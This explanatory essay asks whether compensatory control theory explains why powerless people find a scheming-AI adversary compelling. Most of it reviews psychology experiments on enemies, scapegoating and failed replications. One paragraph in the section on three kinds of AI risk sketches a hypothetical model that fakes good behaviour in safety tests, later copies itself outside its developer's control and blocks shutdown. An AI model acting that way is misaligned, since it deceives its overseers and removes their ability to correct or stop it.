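# Compensatory control theory and the appeal of an AI adversary

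## What is compensatory control, and which AI risks is it meant to explain?

Compensatory control theory, from social psychology, describes what people do when they feel that they have little influence over their own lives. Aaron Kay, a psychologist now at Duke University, and his colleagues introduced it in *God and the government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008), which tried to explain why so many people believe in God and so often defend the political system they live under. They argued that God and the political system both provide order, and that people rely on outside sources of order when they feel less in control. Psychologists have since applied the theory to horoscopes, office hierarchies, stereotypes and conspiracy theories. In 2010 Daniel Sullivan, Mark Landau and Zachary Rothschild extended it to enemies, and proposed that one powerful enemy may be easier to bear than hazards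 that strike at random.

Their proposal bears on artificial intelligence because only some of the dangers that people connect with AI involve an enemy. In one scenario, a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human being, hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them. Other dangers come from competition between companies, or from ordinary software that makes bad decisions about people, without anyone plotting. A person who feels powerless might find the story of the plotting machine the most satisfying, even though it is frightening.

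### How the theory works

Compensatory control theory starts from the idea that people need to believe events have causes and follow some order, and that the thought of chance deciding how their lives go tends to make them anxious. Personal control, a person's belief that they can influence what happens to them, is one source of this sense of order, because anyone who thinks that effort brings results already thinks that results come about for a reason. Belief in a God with a plan, a competent government or a firm set of rules also provides it, even for someone who has no say in any of them.

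Since personal control and outside order meet the same need, either can make up for a shortage of the other. Compensatory control is one direction of this exchange: a person with little personal control relies more on outside order. Friesen (2013), in *Seeking Structure in Social Organization*, a doctoral thesis that Kay co-supervised, illustrates this with an image from the 2008 paper, a glass that is full when a person has their preferred level of structure. Personal control can usually keep it full. When something happens that the person plainly did not control, the level drops, and the person tops it up from outside. The event can be good or bad. Friesen mentions both undeserved fortune and natural disasters, since both happen regardless of what anyone did.

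*Who needs control?* (Gibbs, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a review that Kay co-wrote, divides the process into three stages. First, a loss of personal control weakens a person's belief in an orderly world. The person then does something to strengthen that belief. Once it is restored, they regain a sense of control and return to pursuing their own goals. This last stage distinguishes the theory from a simple account of comfort, because outside order is supposed to help people act.

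Some evidence for it comes from the workplace. In *Structure in transition*, Gibbs, Ortosky and colleagues (2025) studied people starting new jobs, most of them military veterans moving into civilian work. Participants who saw more structure at their new employer, such as clear rules, routines and lines of command, felt more able to do the job, and those who felt more able also tended to feel that they belonged there. Two of the three studies were correlational, so confident employees may have just noticed more structure. The third was an experiment that varied how structured the workplace seemed, and its results were in the same direction.

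The 2008 paper reported five studies. In three experiments, people with lowered personal control believed more in a controlling God or defended their social and political system more. Participants in that state also denied more firmly that chance governed their lives, as one would expect of people protecting a threatened belief. In another experiment, participants came to overrate their own control after researchers cast doubt on the usefulness of outside systems. This result supports the idea that personal and outside control substitute for each other, because a theory that people merely turn to authority when upset would give no reason to expect it. Across 67 nations, lower personal control was associated with higher support for government control, though differences between countries can have many causes, including national wealth.

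People differ in how much order they need, and if the theory is right, losing control should trouble people with a stronger need for order more. In *Personal need for structure shapes the perceived impact of reduced personal control*, Noordewier and Rutjens (2020) asked 161 participants at Leiden University how much they liked a clear and structured life, then had them write about an event in which they had no control. Those with a stronger need for structure rated the event as more important and more unpleasant. Two readers who did not know the hypothesis rated the same stories and found no such difference, so it seems to lie in how the writers felt about their experiences. Two follow-up studies had results in the same direction. For AI, this would mean that the idea of an enemy should appeal most to people who feel powerless and also have a strong need for structure.

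Gibbs and colleagues point out that the vast majority of this research took place in Western countries. They argue that where people think of themselves chiefly as members of a group and are used to adjusting to others, having little individual control is less alarming and need not make the world look disorderly. The theory's explanations of reactions to AI may therefore hold in some societies but not in others.

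### Four ways of restoring control

*Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (Landau, Kay and Whitson, 2015) sorts people's responses to lost control into four strategies. An office worker loses control, for example, when she hears that her firm will cut a fifth of its staff and that she can do nothing about it.

She may bolster her own agency, for example by signing up for a half-marathon, where at least the result depends on how she trains. *To change, but not to preserve!*, a paper on how people follow group norms after losing control, calls this kind of response primary control. People regain a sense of control through the self, for instance by affirming the self in another part of life. They can also do this as members of a group that can achieve what they can't achieve alone.

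She may rely on an outside system that she believes acts on her behalf. For example, she may remind herself that the labour laws are sound and the union is competent, or she may pray. The studies of God and government concern this strategy.

She can also affirm a clear link between action and outcome in the situation that took her control away, for example by persuading herself that the firm never lets go of people who stay late. Landau, Kay and Whitson call this specific structure. Goode, Keefer and Molina found something similar in *A Compensatory Control Account of Meritocracy*. Participants in the United States believed more strongly that hard work guarantees success after the researchers had threatened their sense of control. But Goode and colleagues class that belief with God and government, as an outside system, so the strategies are not sharply distinct.

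Or she may seek simple, clear structure of any kind. She tidies her kitchen cupboards, reads her horoscope and chooses a crime novel in which the detective explains everything. These have nothing to do with the layoffs. Landau, Kay and Whitson added this strategy, nonspecific structure, to three that earlier researchers had described, and devoted most of their review to defending it. It is the boldest of the four because it implies that people will accept order that is useless to them, or even unwelcome.

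Their main evidence is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 55 studies. Across these studies, a reduction in control predicted a preference for nonspecific structure, with an effect size of r = .25, which they call moderate. Research in this field often reports effect sizes as r or d. The measure r shows how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such link. The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. When the groups are of equal size, an r of .25 corresponds to a d of about 0.5. If scores also follow a bell curve, the average person who has lost control scores higher than about 69 per cent of the comparison group, though the two groups still overlap a great deal.

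Friesen recounts an experiment by Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues that tested whether people would accept a worse outlook in exchange for order. Participants read two descriptions of how a degenerative disease might progress. In one, the mind declined through five fixed stages. In the other, the symptoms came in no set order, but the outlook was more hopeful. Some participants had first gone through a control threat, an experimental procedure meant to briefly lower a person's sense of personal control. Of these, 46 per cent preferred the orderly disease with the worse outlook, compared with 18 per cent of the others. That is a large shift for a brief exercise, but most people under control threat still did not prefer the orderly disease.

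Friesen's experiments suggest that people under control threat want predictable order rather than simply someone in charge. Participants who lacked control liked hierarchies more than other participants did, and found jobs that uphold hierarchy more appealing even when the job had low status. When Friesen described a hierarchy as unstructured, the effect reversed, and participants who lacked control found hierarchy unappealing. An AI system might likewise be immensely powerful without making the world seem any more predictable.

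These results indicate that an enemy's appeal must come from making events easier to interpret, since an enemy acts against the self and cannot serve as an outside system that acts for it. Gibbs and colleagues accept that hostile agents can have this effect. They cite findings that people with a greater desire for structure more often attribute disputed news stories to deliberate deception, and that people who feel little personal control more readily believe that a powerful group other than their own is secretly coordinating its actions. Both beliefs give people an explanation as well as someone to blame.

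### The experiment on belief in God

The best-known test of the theory is the first study in Kay and colleagues' paper. Participants recalled and briefly described something positive that had happened to them in the past few months. Half recalled an event over which they had total control, and half an event over which they had absolutely no control. Because all the events were positive, a difference between the groups could not come from some participants having just relived a misfortune.

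Participants then rated one of two beliefs about God. Some rated how likely it was that God, or some other nonhuman entity, controls at least part of what happens in the universe, and whether events unfold according to that being's plan. Others rated whether God exists as a creator. The analysis also accounted for how religious participants considered themselves. Those who had recalled an event outside their control believed more strongly in a controlling God, but belief in a creating God did not differ between the recall groups.

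The argument rests mostly on the contrast between God as controller and God as creator. Only belief in a God who directs events increased, which suggests that participants were seeking the control this God exercises. If losing control just made people reach for comforting or familiar ideas, belief in a God who made the world should have increased as much, since both ideas are familiar and most believers find both comforting. Kay and colleagues also found that the recall task did not significantly change participants' ratings of their own religiousness. The effect, if real, was specific to belief in a controlling God, as the theory predicts.

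There are two reasons for caution. First, the study had only nine people in each group, and in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019), Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay himself, did not replicate the effect in 829 people. Second, Hoogeveen and colleagues observe that later versions of the theory count almost any orderly picture of the world as a means of compensation. Since a universe with a creator is such a picture, belief in a creating God could rise too under the broader theory. A theory that fits the results whether or not that belief rises is harder to refute than the one Kay and colleagues tested in 2008, and applying it to AI raises the same problem.

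The design suggests that a good test about AI would compare an AI system that directs events according to a plan with an equally dangerous one that has no plan, to see whether people with little personal control prefer to believe in the planner. If the planning AI were compared with a milder danger, the test could not separate the appeal of the plan from the size of the threat.

### Three kinds of AI risk

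In an AI adversary scenario, a capable AI system pursues its own goals against human interests. The version that best fits the idea of an enemy involves scheming, in which the system feigns good behaviour to hide its real goals until it can act on them. Suppose a company trains a model that acquires a goal its developers never intended. The model works out that they would retrain it if they noticed, so it behaves perfectly in every safety test. Months after its release, when thousands of businesses depend on it, it copies itself to computers outside the company's control and starts to block attempts to shut it down.

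Structural AI risk is harm that arises from competition, incentives and institutions without any single agent intending it. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe set out the usual version of the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They objected to the tendency to sort AI dangers into accidents and deliberate misuse, because both categories focus on the final cause of harm, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's abuse of the tool, and neglect how a technology changes the situation in which everyone acts.

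Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI systems take over those roles, the need weakens. A state that draws its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to citizens whose wages it no longer taxes. No company or ministry has to want this outcome, and each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, but people may end up unable to recover their influence. In its worst form this is as grave as a takeover by a scheming system, so comparing the two is fairer than comparing either with a smaller harm.

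Everyday AI harm is harm from present uses of AI, such as job loss, biased decisions, fraud and misinformation. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes one of the best-documented cases, in which the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for fraud checks. The algorithm treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and demanded money back, which drove many into debt. People were to blame for this harm, but no mastermind planned it. Other everyday harms do have a villain, such as a swindler who clones a relative's voice and phones to ask for money. If enemies draw people's attention, the swindler should hold it better than the biased algorithm, even though both are everyday harms.

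### The hypothesis and the claims it depends on

Applied to these risks, the hypothesis is that people who feel little personal control find the AI adversary scenario more compelling than structural AI risk or everyday AI harm, in part because a single powerful enemy makes the dangers of AI seem orderly. It combines four claims, and it needs all of them:

- A loss of personal control raises enemy attribution, which means that people credit an enemy with more influence over events.
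- An AI adversary works as such an enemy in people's minds, although it is a machine, and for most people an imagined one.
- People do favour the AI adversary scenario over the other kinds of AI risk.
- Low personal control is part of the reason why they favour it.

Different evidence is relevant to each. Laboratory experiments can test whether losing control affects what people believe about enemies without mentioning AI. Whether an AI system can fill the enemy's role depends on how people imagine such a system, particularly whether they think it has intelligible purposes. Surveys can find out which AI risks people favour, provided that the researchers decide what favouring means, since someone may think a scheming AI improbable and still be unable to stop reading about it, or judge it the most likely catastrophe and rarely think about it.

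The hardest claim to establish is that personal control explains why people favour the AI adversary scenario. They might favour it because films have made it familiar, because the stakes are so high, or because they have heard the arguments and found them good. If personal control plays no part, the theory is the wrong explanation for a real preference. And if people do not favour the scenario at all, the theory has no preference to explain, even if the experiments on enemies are sound.

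The hypothesis requires all four claims to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each claim a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, would have to give the whole hypothesis about 24 per cent (0.7⁴).

The evidence and the hypothesis also cover different time scales. A control threat lasts a few minutes and concerns one remembered event, whereas the feeling that might attract someone to stories about a scheming AI would presumably last for months or years. Kay and colleagues meant their theory to cover both brief and lasting shortages of control. But people who have felt powerless for a long time differ from others in many other ways, including income, health and trust in institutions, and any of these could affect what they think about AI.

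## What did the experiments on enemies and loss of control find?

The claim that losing personal control leads people to attribute more influence to enemies rests mainly on four experiments that Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild (2010) reported in *An Existential Function of Enemyship*. They use "enemyship" to mean the belief that someone is using power and influence to undermine you. The finding is theirs, not Kay's, and the idea behind it came from the earlier writer Ernest Becker.

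### Becker's idea

Becker, an American cultural anthropologist, argued in *Angel in Armor* (1969) that people use enemies to cope with a world that has more dangers than anyone can keep track of. No one can guard against every disease, car crash and storm, but a person who traces these dangers to a single adversary has something to watch. Sullivan, Landau and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Searching for the root of all evil*, a chapter in van Prooijen and van Lange's *Power, Politics, and Paranoia*, that human enemies are relatively easy to predict, avoid and even defeat.

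Becker thought the fear of death underlay all this. He also thought that enemies let people feel virtuous by contrast and shift their guilt onto someone else. Sullivan and colleagues accept most of this account, but their 2010 experiments test only the claim about control, which could be true even if the fear of death has little to do with it.

They took two further ideas from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and tested them in the third and fourth experiments. One is that people tend to credit their enemies with vague powers beyond ordinary understanding. The other is that people turn to enemies when they can't rely on their institutions, and otherwise put their faith in a government or a god.

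### How much influence people give their enemies

In the first experiment, Sullivan and colleagues reminded participants of hazards such as natural disasters and airborne diseases, and measured how much they held a personal enemy responsible for possible misfortunes, including lost computer files and suspicious activity on a bank account. After the reminder, participants who generally felt little control over their lives credited the enemy with more influence, but those who generally felt in control did not.

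The misfortunes were unrelated to the hazards. For example, the risk of catching flu is no evidence that a rival has been deleting your files, so participants were probably not inferring one from the other. The experiment is weaker evidence about personal control itself, because the researchers measured how much control people usually felt and could not assign it. People who feel little control may also be more anxious or mistrustful, and either trait could make them quicker to suspect an enemy.

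In the second experiment, the researchers tried to directly lower University of Kansas undergraduates' sense of personal control shortly before the 2008 presidential election between Barack Obama and John McCain. According to Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy*, half of the students judged whether statements such as "I have control over whether I am exposed to a disease" were true, while the other half judged statements about trivial matters, such as how much television they watched. All the students then said how strongly they believed that the side they opposed was plotting to steal the election, for example by manipulating voting machines. Students who had thought about what they could not control believed in the plot more strongly. Each student's enemy was the candidate they opposed, so the result is not specific to one party's supporters.

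This comparison changed more than control. Disease and unemployment are frightening as well as hard to control, while television is neither. Kay's experiment on belief in God avoided this problem by asking everyone to recall something pleasant. In the election study, students may have become more suspicious because they were worried, or because the hazards made them think of dying. In their 2014 chapter, Sullivan and colleagues describe experiments in which thoughts of death made people more aggressive towards members of an opposing political party. These other explanations are a problem for the hypothesis about AI, which concerns personal control in particular. They matter little to followers of Becker, who believe that a sense of control protects people from the fear of death.

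In the third experiment, students read one of two essays about the United States. One described a government well able to handle the recession and police who were bringing crime down. The other described a government that could not cope and crime that was rising despite the authorities' best efforts. Students then saw a list of hypothetical events and chose whether each was most likely caused by a friend, an enemy, or neither, meaning that it happened at random.

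A control threat led students who had read the reassuring essay to see the government as more powerful, and those who had read the alarming essay to see their personal enemies as more powerful. The alarming essay alone would not explain why the control threat made a difference among students who had all read it, though reading that crime is rising could by itself have made them more suspicious of other people.

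Finding an enemy therefore seems to be one of several ways to cope, and the one people use when they have no better source of order. If so, feeling powerless should draw people less strongly to stories about an AI adversary when they trust their government to keep AI companies in check. Sullivan suggested to Pacific Standard that universal medical insurance or reliable police protection might reduce the tendency to look for enemies. His prediction is about whole societies, so experiments on students can't establish it.

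Sullivan and colleagues cite historical support from the psychologist Ervin Staub, who examined cases of genocide, including the Holocaust and the killing of Armenians in Turkey, and found that all of them took place amid economic trouble, violence or rapid technological change. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because cases chosen for having ended in genocide cannot show how many societies went through similar trouble without persecuting anyone.

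The 2014 chapter gives the direction of the 2010 results but no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it does not show how strong the effects were. For a 2024 conference poster, *Perceiving Threat from Close Others*, Rossmaier, Suo and colleagues measured beliefs about enemies among 990 people in Kenya, Ghana, Japan and the United States. They found more of these beliefs in collectivist regions, where, according to Gibbs and colleagues, a lack of individual control is less alarming. If both are right, a lack of personal control can't be the main source of enemy beliefs everywhere.

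### Can an enemy make people feel more in control?

The fourth experiment tested how believing in an enemy affects people. Sullivan and colleagues first made participants feel less in control, then had them read a description of Al-Qaeda, the terrorist group behind the September 11 attacks. The description presented the group as enigmatic and poorly understood, as weak, or as having well-understood powers. Participants who read that it was enigmatic reported more personal control than the others. They also saw less random risk in their future, and the researchers concluded that this was why they felt more in control.

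This result is surprising because most people would expect a weak terrorist group to be more reassuring. Sullivan and colleagues explain it with Douglas's idea about vague powers. If nobody knows what an enemy can do, people can blame it for almost any danger. Once they know its abilities and shortcomings, they can see that it could not have caused many of those dangers, which then seem random again.

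That explanation fits awkwardly with Becker's view that enemies help because people can monitor them, since an enemy with mysterious abilities is hard to monitor. The two ideas are compatible if people need to know who the enemy is but not what it can do. Sullivan and colleagues' account seems to require this, but the experiment varied only how well people understood the enemy's powers, and everyone knew the enemy's name.

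The result also rests on comparing different descriptions of one enemy. The 2014 chapter contains no comparison with people who lost control and then thought about no enemy, so the result shows that a mysterious enemy is more reassuring than a weak or familiar one, but not whether it is more reassuring than having none. The drop in perceived risk concerned random dangers, so a participant could come to worry less about accidents while worrying more about terrorism.

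### Blaming a scapegoat for climate change

Rothschild, Landau and colleagues (2012) then studied a related habit, scapegoating, in *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating*. Scapegoating means blaming someone for a misfortune that is largely due to other causes. They distinguish a scapegoat, which explains one bad thing that has already happened or is happening now, from an enemy, which people use to account for many dangers that might still come. If people blame a single software company for every lost job in town, the company is a scapegoat in this sense, while a hidden AI system they suspect of causing power cuts, market crashes and missing files is an enemy.

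They argued that people look for scapegoats to reduce guilt when they feel partly responsible for some harm, and to regain a sense of control when they don't know what caused it. The experiments tested both motives, but only the second is part of the hypothesis about AI.

In the first experiment, researchers recruited 114 people on a university campus and paid them in candy. One group read that the causes of environmental destruction were unknown, and rated how much control they had over things like tornadoes and drought. Another group rated how often they did things that damage the environment, such as driving when they could walk. The rest answered harmless questions about their daily lives. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how much oil companies deserved blame and punishment.

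The average was 3.94 among people who had answered the harmless questions, 4.53 among those the researchers had made to feel guilty, and 4.66 among those who had read that the causes were unknown. The last average is about 0.7 standard deviations above the first, a fairly large effect for a questionnaire. The statistical analysis suggested that guilt explained part of the extra blame in the second group, and a lower sense of control explained part of it in the third. However, the researchers measured control with a single statement about being unable to prevent worsening environmental conditions, and only the two threatened groups had been thinking about environmental damage.

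The second experiment removed that difference. All 61 students read about the dangers of climate change, and only the stated cause varied: their own generation, middle-aged Americans, or something scientists could not identify. Each student then wrote a few sentences about either something that made them feel like a decent person or something in their lives that they controlled completely. Afterwards they rated how much blame international corporations deserved.

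If people blame others to regain control, they should blame others less after writing about something they control. This happened among students who had read that the cause was unknown. Those who wrote about something they controlled gave an average blame rating of 2.92, compared with 4.37 for those who wrote about being decent. Among students who had read that their own generation was responsible, writing about being decent reduced blame, but writing about control did not.

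This is the best evidence in the paper that control matters in itself, because the researchers raised it directly instead of only measuring it. But the effect is implausibly large. The gap between 4.37 and 2.92 is more than two standard deviations, about four times the average effect in Landau, Kay and Whitson's meta-analysis. A few sentences of writing are unlikely to change people's opinions that much. The 61 students were split into six groups of only about ten, and statistically significant differences between groups that small tend to be overestimates.

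The third experiment is the closest to the one about Al-Qaeda. Of 64 students, half read that the cause of climate change was unknown and half read that their own generation was responsible. The computer then assigned each student to rate either the oil companies, a believable culprit, or the Amish, a religious community known for avoiding much modern technology. Finally, the students answered the same question that Sullivan and colleagues had used, about how much control they had over what happened in their lives.

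Among students who had read that the cause was unknown, those who rated the oil companies reported an average sense of control of 4.81 out of 6, compared with 4.11 for those who rated the Amish. This difference was barely statistically significant. Among students who had read that their own generation was responsible, those who rated the oil companies felt less in control than those who rated the Amish (3.94 compared with 4.92). A culprit seems to give people a sense of control when they lack an explanation, but if they already see themselves as partly responsible, it may take away some of the control that came with that responsibility.

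Contrary to the model, students who had read that the cause was unknown felt guiltier after rating the oil companies than after rating the Amish. Rothschild and colleagues suggest that the companies may have reminded students of their own driving and electricity use. That is plausible, but if it is right, the two reasons for scapegoating are harder to separate than the model implies.

There is also a difficulty with calling this scapegoating, because oil companies do contribute to climate change. The students knew this, rating the companies' contribution at 4.78 out of 6 and that of the Amish at 1.93. Blaming the companies more is only a mistake if people started out blaming them the right amount, but the experiments did not measure what the right amount is. They show that people's sense of control affects how much they blame someone, but not that the blame is undeserved.

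### Anger and the will to act

Compensatory control theory says that outside order helps people resume pursuing their goals. The climate experiments found little evidence that having someone to blame does this. Among students who had read that the cause was unknown, those who could blame the oil companies were not significantly more willing to act on climate change than those who rated the Amish. Among students who had read that their own generation was responsible, being able to blame the companies made them less willing to act, apparently because they felt less guilty.

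Anger may be what makes an enemy reassuring. Motro and Sullivan (2017), in *Could two negative emotions be a positive?*, ran three studies with a total of 673 students and working adults. They drew on appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people interpret what is happening to them. Anger usually comes with a sense of knowing who is at fault and being able to do something about it, while anxiety comes with uncertainty. Motro and Sullivan therefore expected anxious people to feel better off if they could also be angry at an enemy.

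The results supported these predictions. After a threat that made them anxious, participants who were also angry at an enemy felt more certain and more in control, and this went with higher motivation. In the earlier work, an enemy helped by making danger easier to explain. Here part of the benefit came from anger, which people don't always feel towards an enemy. Someone can be terrified of an enemy without being angry at it, and these results give no reason to think that person would feel more in control.

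### Do people prefer an enemy to chance?

A popular version of these findings is that people would rather face an enemy than a random danger. Pacific Standard's article comes close to this, describing one strong enemy as less frightening than the thought that our well-being depends on things we can't control. The researchers sometimes make similar claims. In the 2014 chapter, Sullivan and colleagues predict that people whose control is under threat will be "most desirous of having powerful enemies", but the election study they then describe as a test measured whether students believed in a plot, not whether they wanted an enemy. Rothschild and colleagues are more careful, and say only that people may possibly prefer a believable culprit to no explanation.

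People can believe that an enemy caused their troubles, and even feel relieved by that belief, without preferring to have an enemy. Suppose a shopkeeper's window breaks twice in a month. She may come to think a competitor is behind it, and may even feel calmer because now she can put up a camera. But if asked to choose between a competitor who smashes windows and a run of bad luck, she might well choose the bad luck.

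The first three experiments measured beliefs of this kind. The fourth measured relief, which comes closer to preference, since people often want what makes them feel better. But the researchers assigned participants a description of Al-Qaeda and then asked them how they felt. Some who felt more in control after reading about a mysterious terrorist group might still have preferred a world where the group was weak.

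The experiment with the two essays about the government did let students attribute an event to chance instead of an agent. But they were choosing the most likely cause, not the one they would have preferred, so a student who blamed an enemy for a misfortune may have been sorry to reach that conclusion.

In the experiments reported in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), participants judged whether another person had influenced the outcome of a gamble. They suspected this more often when they lost than when they won, even though they knew that both outcomes were equally likely. The tendency appeared without any attempt to lower their sense of control. These results are also not evidence that people are glad to find someone behind their bad luck.

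Two other experiments did measure what people found attractive. Stollberg, Fritsche and Bäcker (2015, *Striving for group agency*) found that after a control threat, people were more drawn to groups that work together towards shared goals, but participants belonged to these groups or could join them, so the groups were potential allies. The disease experiment by Rutjens and colleagues offered a choice between order and randomness, but it included no enemy.

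To find out whether people prefer an enemy, researchers would need to combine the two designs. They could put some participants through a control threat, then ask everyone which of two equally likely and equally harmful dangers they would rather face, one caused by an enemy and the other by chance. If the popular version is right, the participants who went through the control threat should choose the enemy more often than the others. None of the results that Sullivan, Rothschild and their colleagues reported in 2010 and 2012 comes from such a choice.

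The experiments on enemy attribution are therefore relevant to whether people find an AI adversary believable. They provide much less support for the idea that people are drawn to the scenario, or would rather think about a scheming machine than an impersonal economic process.

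## Do the effects of losing control hold up when the studies are repeated?

The enemy experiments were small, and most of them briefly threatened people's sense of control and then asked about their beliefs, a common method in compensatory control research. Other researchers have since used control threats with far more participants, and in most of these studies the threat changed people's beliefs little or not at all. People who generally feel little control over their lives do hold somewhat different beliefs from people who feel in charge, but that association has several possible explanations.

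### A larger test of the experiment on belief in God

Other researchers had cited Kay and colleagues' 2008 paper about 600 times by September 2018. Yet as far as Hoogeveen and colleagues knew, nobody had run a large, direct repeat of its first study, in which recalling an uncontrollable event strengthened belief in a controlling God. They ran one as a registered report, agreeing their hypotheses and analyses with the journal's reviewers before collecting data. This stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the answer they hoped for. Kay co-authored the new study, so it is hard to dismiss as a careless copy by people who misunderstood the theory.

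Hoogeveen and colleagues pooled the original result with earlier follow-up tests of the same effect, and estimated that a control threat raised belief in a controlling God by about 0.6 standard deviations. But most of the follow-up tests had fewer than 50 participants, and nearly all gave only weak support individually. The exception was a conference poster with a graph that appeared to show an average rating of about 7.8 on a scale that ended at 7. Hoogeveen and colleagues wrote to ask for details of the poster but received no reply.

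The replication had 438 participants in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States, and used the original memory task and questions. Dutch participants who recalled an uncontrollable event rated their belief in a controlling God at an average of 2.55 out of 7, compared with 2.76 for those who recalled an event they controlled, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the United States the averages were 3.37 and 3.20, a difference in the predicted direction but tiny compared with the standard deviation of more than two points.

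### What a Bayes factor measures

An ordinary significance test cannot distinguish an effect that does not exist from one that the study was too small to detect. Hoogeveen and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is an effect

Suppose a coin lands heads 10 times in 20 tosses. A fair coin does this about 17.6 per cent of the time, and a coin weighted to land heads 70 per cent of the time does it about 3.1 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 5.7 in favour of the fair coin. The tosses should make anyone more inclined to think the coin is fair, but they don't prove it.

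The Dutch results were 5.41 times as likely if the control threat had no effect as if it had one, and the American results were 11.16 times as likely. Following convention, Hoogeveen and colleagues call the Dutch figure moderate evidence against an effect and the American figure strong evidence. How much someone should change their mind also depends on what they thought before. On the Dutch data alone, someone who gave the effect even odds should now think there is an 84 per cent chance that it is absent, and someone who thought it four times as likely to exist as not should now slightly doubt it.

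The result also depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis predicts, because a small real effect can look more like no effect when the predicted one is large. Hoogeveen and colleagues argue that they avoided this problem by using a large enough sample and predicting a modest enough effect. Their data are still compatible with a very small effect, perhaps a few hundredths of a standard deviation, but an effect that small would not explain much about why people believe in God.

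### The control threat did not lower people's sense of control

Participants recalled the kind of event the researchers asked for. Those asked to recall an uncontrollable event rated their control over it at 2.85 out of 7 in the Netherlands and 2.32 in the United States, while those asked to recall a controllable one gave ratings of 5.62 and 5.89. But when the researchers asked how much people felt in control of their own lives, the two groups gave nearly identical answers, differing by 0.008 standard deviations in the Netherlands and 0.081 in the United States.

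The memories people described may explain this. One American participant recalled a dinner at which a neighbour had quietly paid the bill. This was outside the participant's control, but it seems unlikely to make anyone feel powerless. Another 70 people could not think of a suitable event, though leaving them out did not change the conclusion.

If the memory task did not make people feel less in control, the replication did not really test what happens when they do. But the 2008 experiment used the same task, so the task's failure in the replication also casts doubt on the original result. Kay and colleagues had checked the task in a separate pilot study, where it did lower people's sense of control. They left the check out of the main study because they expected participants who had just affirmed their belief in God to feel better already. That can't explain the replication's result, because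 belief in God did not rise there, so nothing should have restored participants' sense of control before the check.

Hoogeveen and colleagues also looked at how much control participants generally felt, whatever event they had recalled. Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more strongly in a controlling God. The evidence for this association was very strong, but the association was weak. In a random pair of Americans, the one who felt less in control would have the stronger belief about 57 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. There was no association among the Dutch.

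Even the American result may not support the theory. Someone who believes God directs everything has reason to think they direct less of it themselves, so the belief could lower their sense of personal control instead of making up for a lack of it.

### Why nine people in each group were too few

Statistical power is the probability that a study gets a significant result if the effect is real, and researchers often aim for at least 80 per cent. Hoogeveen and colleagues calculated that the original comparison had 17 per cent power if the effect was as large as the average in Landau, Kay and Whitson's meta-analysis, and 12 per cent if it was as large as a later, corrected average.

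The numbers are so low because the averages of small groups vary a lot by chance. With nine people in each group, a few unusually devout or sceptical participants can shift a group's average a long way. The gap between two such averages typically misses its true value by √(2/9), or about 0.47 standard deviations. To count as significant at the usual 5 per cent level, the gap must be about 2.12 times that large, or one full standard deviation. That is twice the true effect if losing control really raises belief by half a standard deviation.

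The experiment could succeed only if chance made the measured effect roughly twice as large as the real one, which would happen in about one attempt in six. If the real effect is 0.38 standard deviations, as in the corrected average, the measured effect would have to be more than two and a half times as large, which would happen in about one attempt in eight.

This means that the original result was weak evidence for the effect, though the effect may still be real. When there is no real effect, a study still gets a significant result about 5 per cent of the time. A significant result from a study with a power of 0.12 to 0.17 is therefore only about 2.4 to 3.4 times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not. The Dutch half of the replication alone is stronger evidence against the effect.

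### Seeing patterns that are not there

Another influential paper, *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008), reported six experiments on whether people who lack control see meaningful connections in random or unrelated material. Participants who lacked control were more likely to see images in visual noise, find false correlations in stock market information, suspect conspiracies and develop superstitions. The effect was smaller when participants had a chance to affirm their own worth. Whitson and Galinsky took this to mean that the false patterns met a need for order, since people looked for them less when they felt secure for another reason.

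People who believe in a hidden enemy connect events that may be unrelated. If lacking control makes people see more such connections in general, it could also make them more likely to believe that an AI system is behind events.

*Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (Van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reports seven experiments on the same idea. Three measured magical thinking, one conspiracy beliefs, one paranormal beliefs, and two agency detection, the tendency to see an intentional agent behind an event. Control threats had no effect on any of these outcomes, and Bayesian analyses gave positive evidence that there was no effect. The agency detection experiments are the most relevant to an AI adversary because they tested whether people see an agent at all. Van Elk also worked on the replication on belief in God, so the two projects are not fully independent,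 but they tested different outcomes.

A smaller Norwegian project, *Rationality and perception*, also failed to replicate the pattern effect. Participants in the low-control group were more reluctant to report a pattern than the comparison group, and they were worse at the task. They were no more likely to explain natural phenomena by purposes or intentions.

### Conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories are the closest thing to an enemy that researchers have studied in large samples. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2020) reports six online experiments, most of which asked participants to recall a situation they had not controlled. Threatening control did not increase conspiracy belief in any of them. The average effect across five of the experiments, excluding one in which the threat had not lowered participants' sense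 of control, was −0.03 standard deviations.

In the first experiment, 272 people wrote about a situation they had not controlled, a situation they had controlled, or the previous night's dinner. Writing about an uncontrolled situation lowered people's sense of control, which the replication on belief in God had failed to do. They scored about 0.6 standard deviations lower than the dinner group on a questionnaire about control over their lives. But they did not believe in conspiracies more strongly. Their average was 3.66 out of 7, compared with 3.99 for the dinner group, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. A failure to make people feel less in control is therefore unlikely to explain this result.

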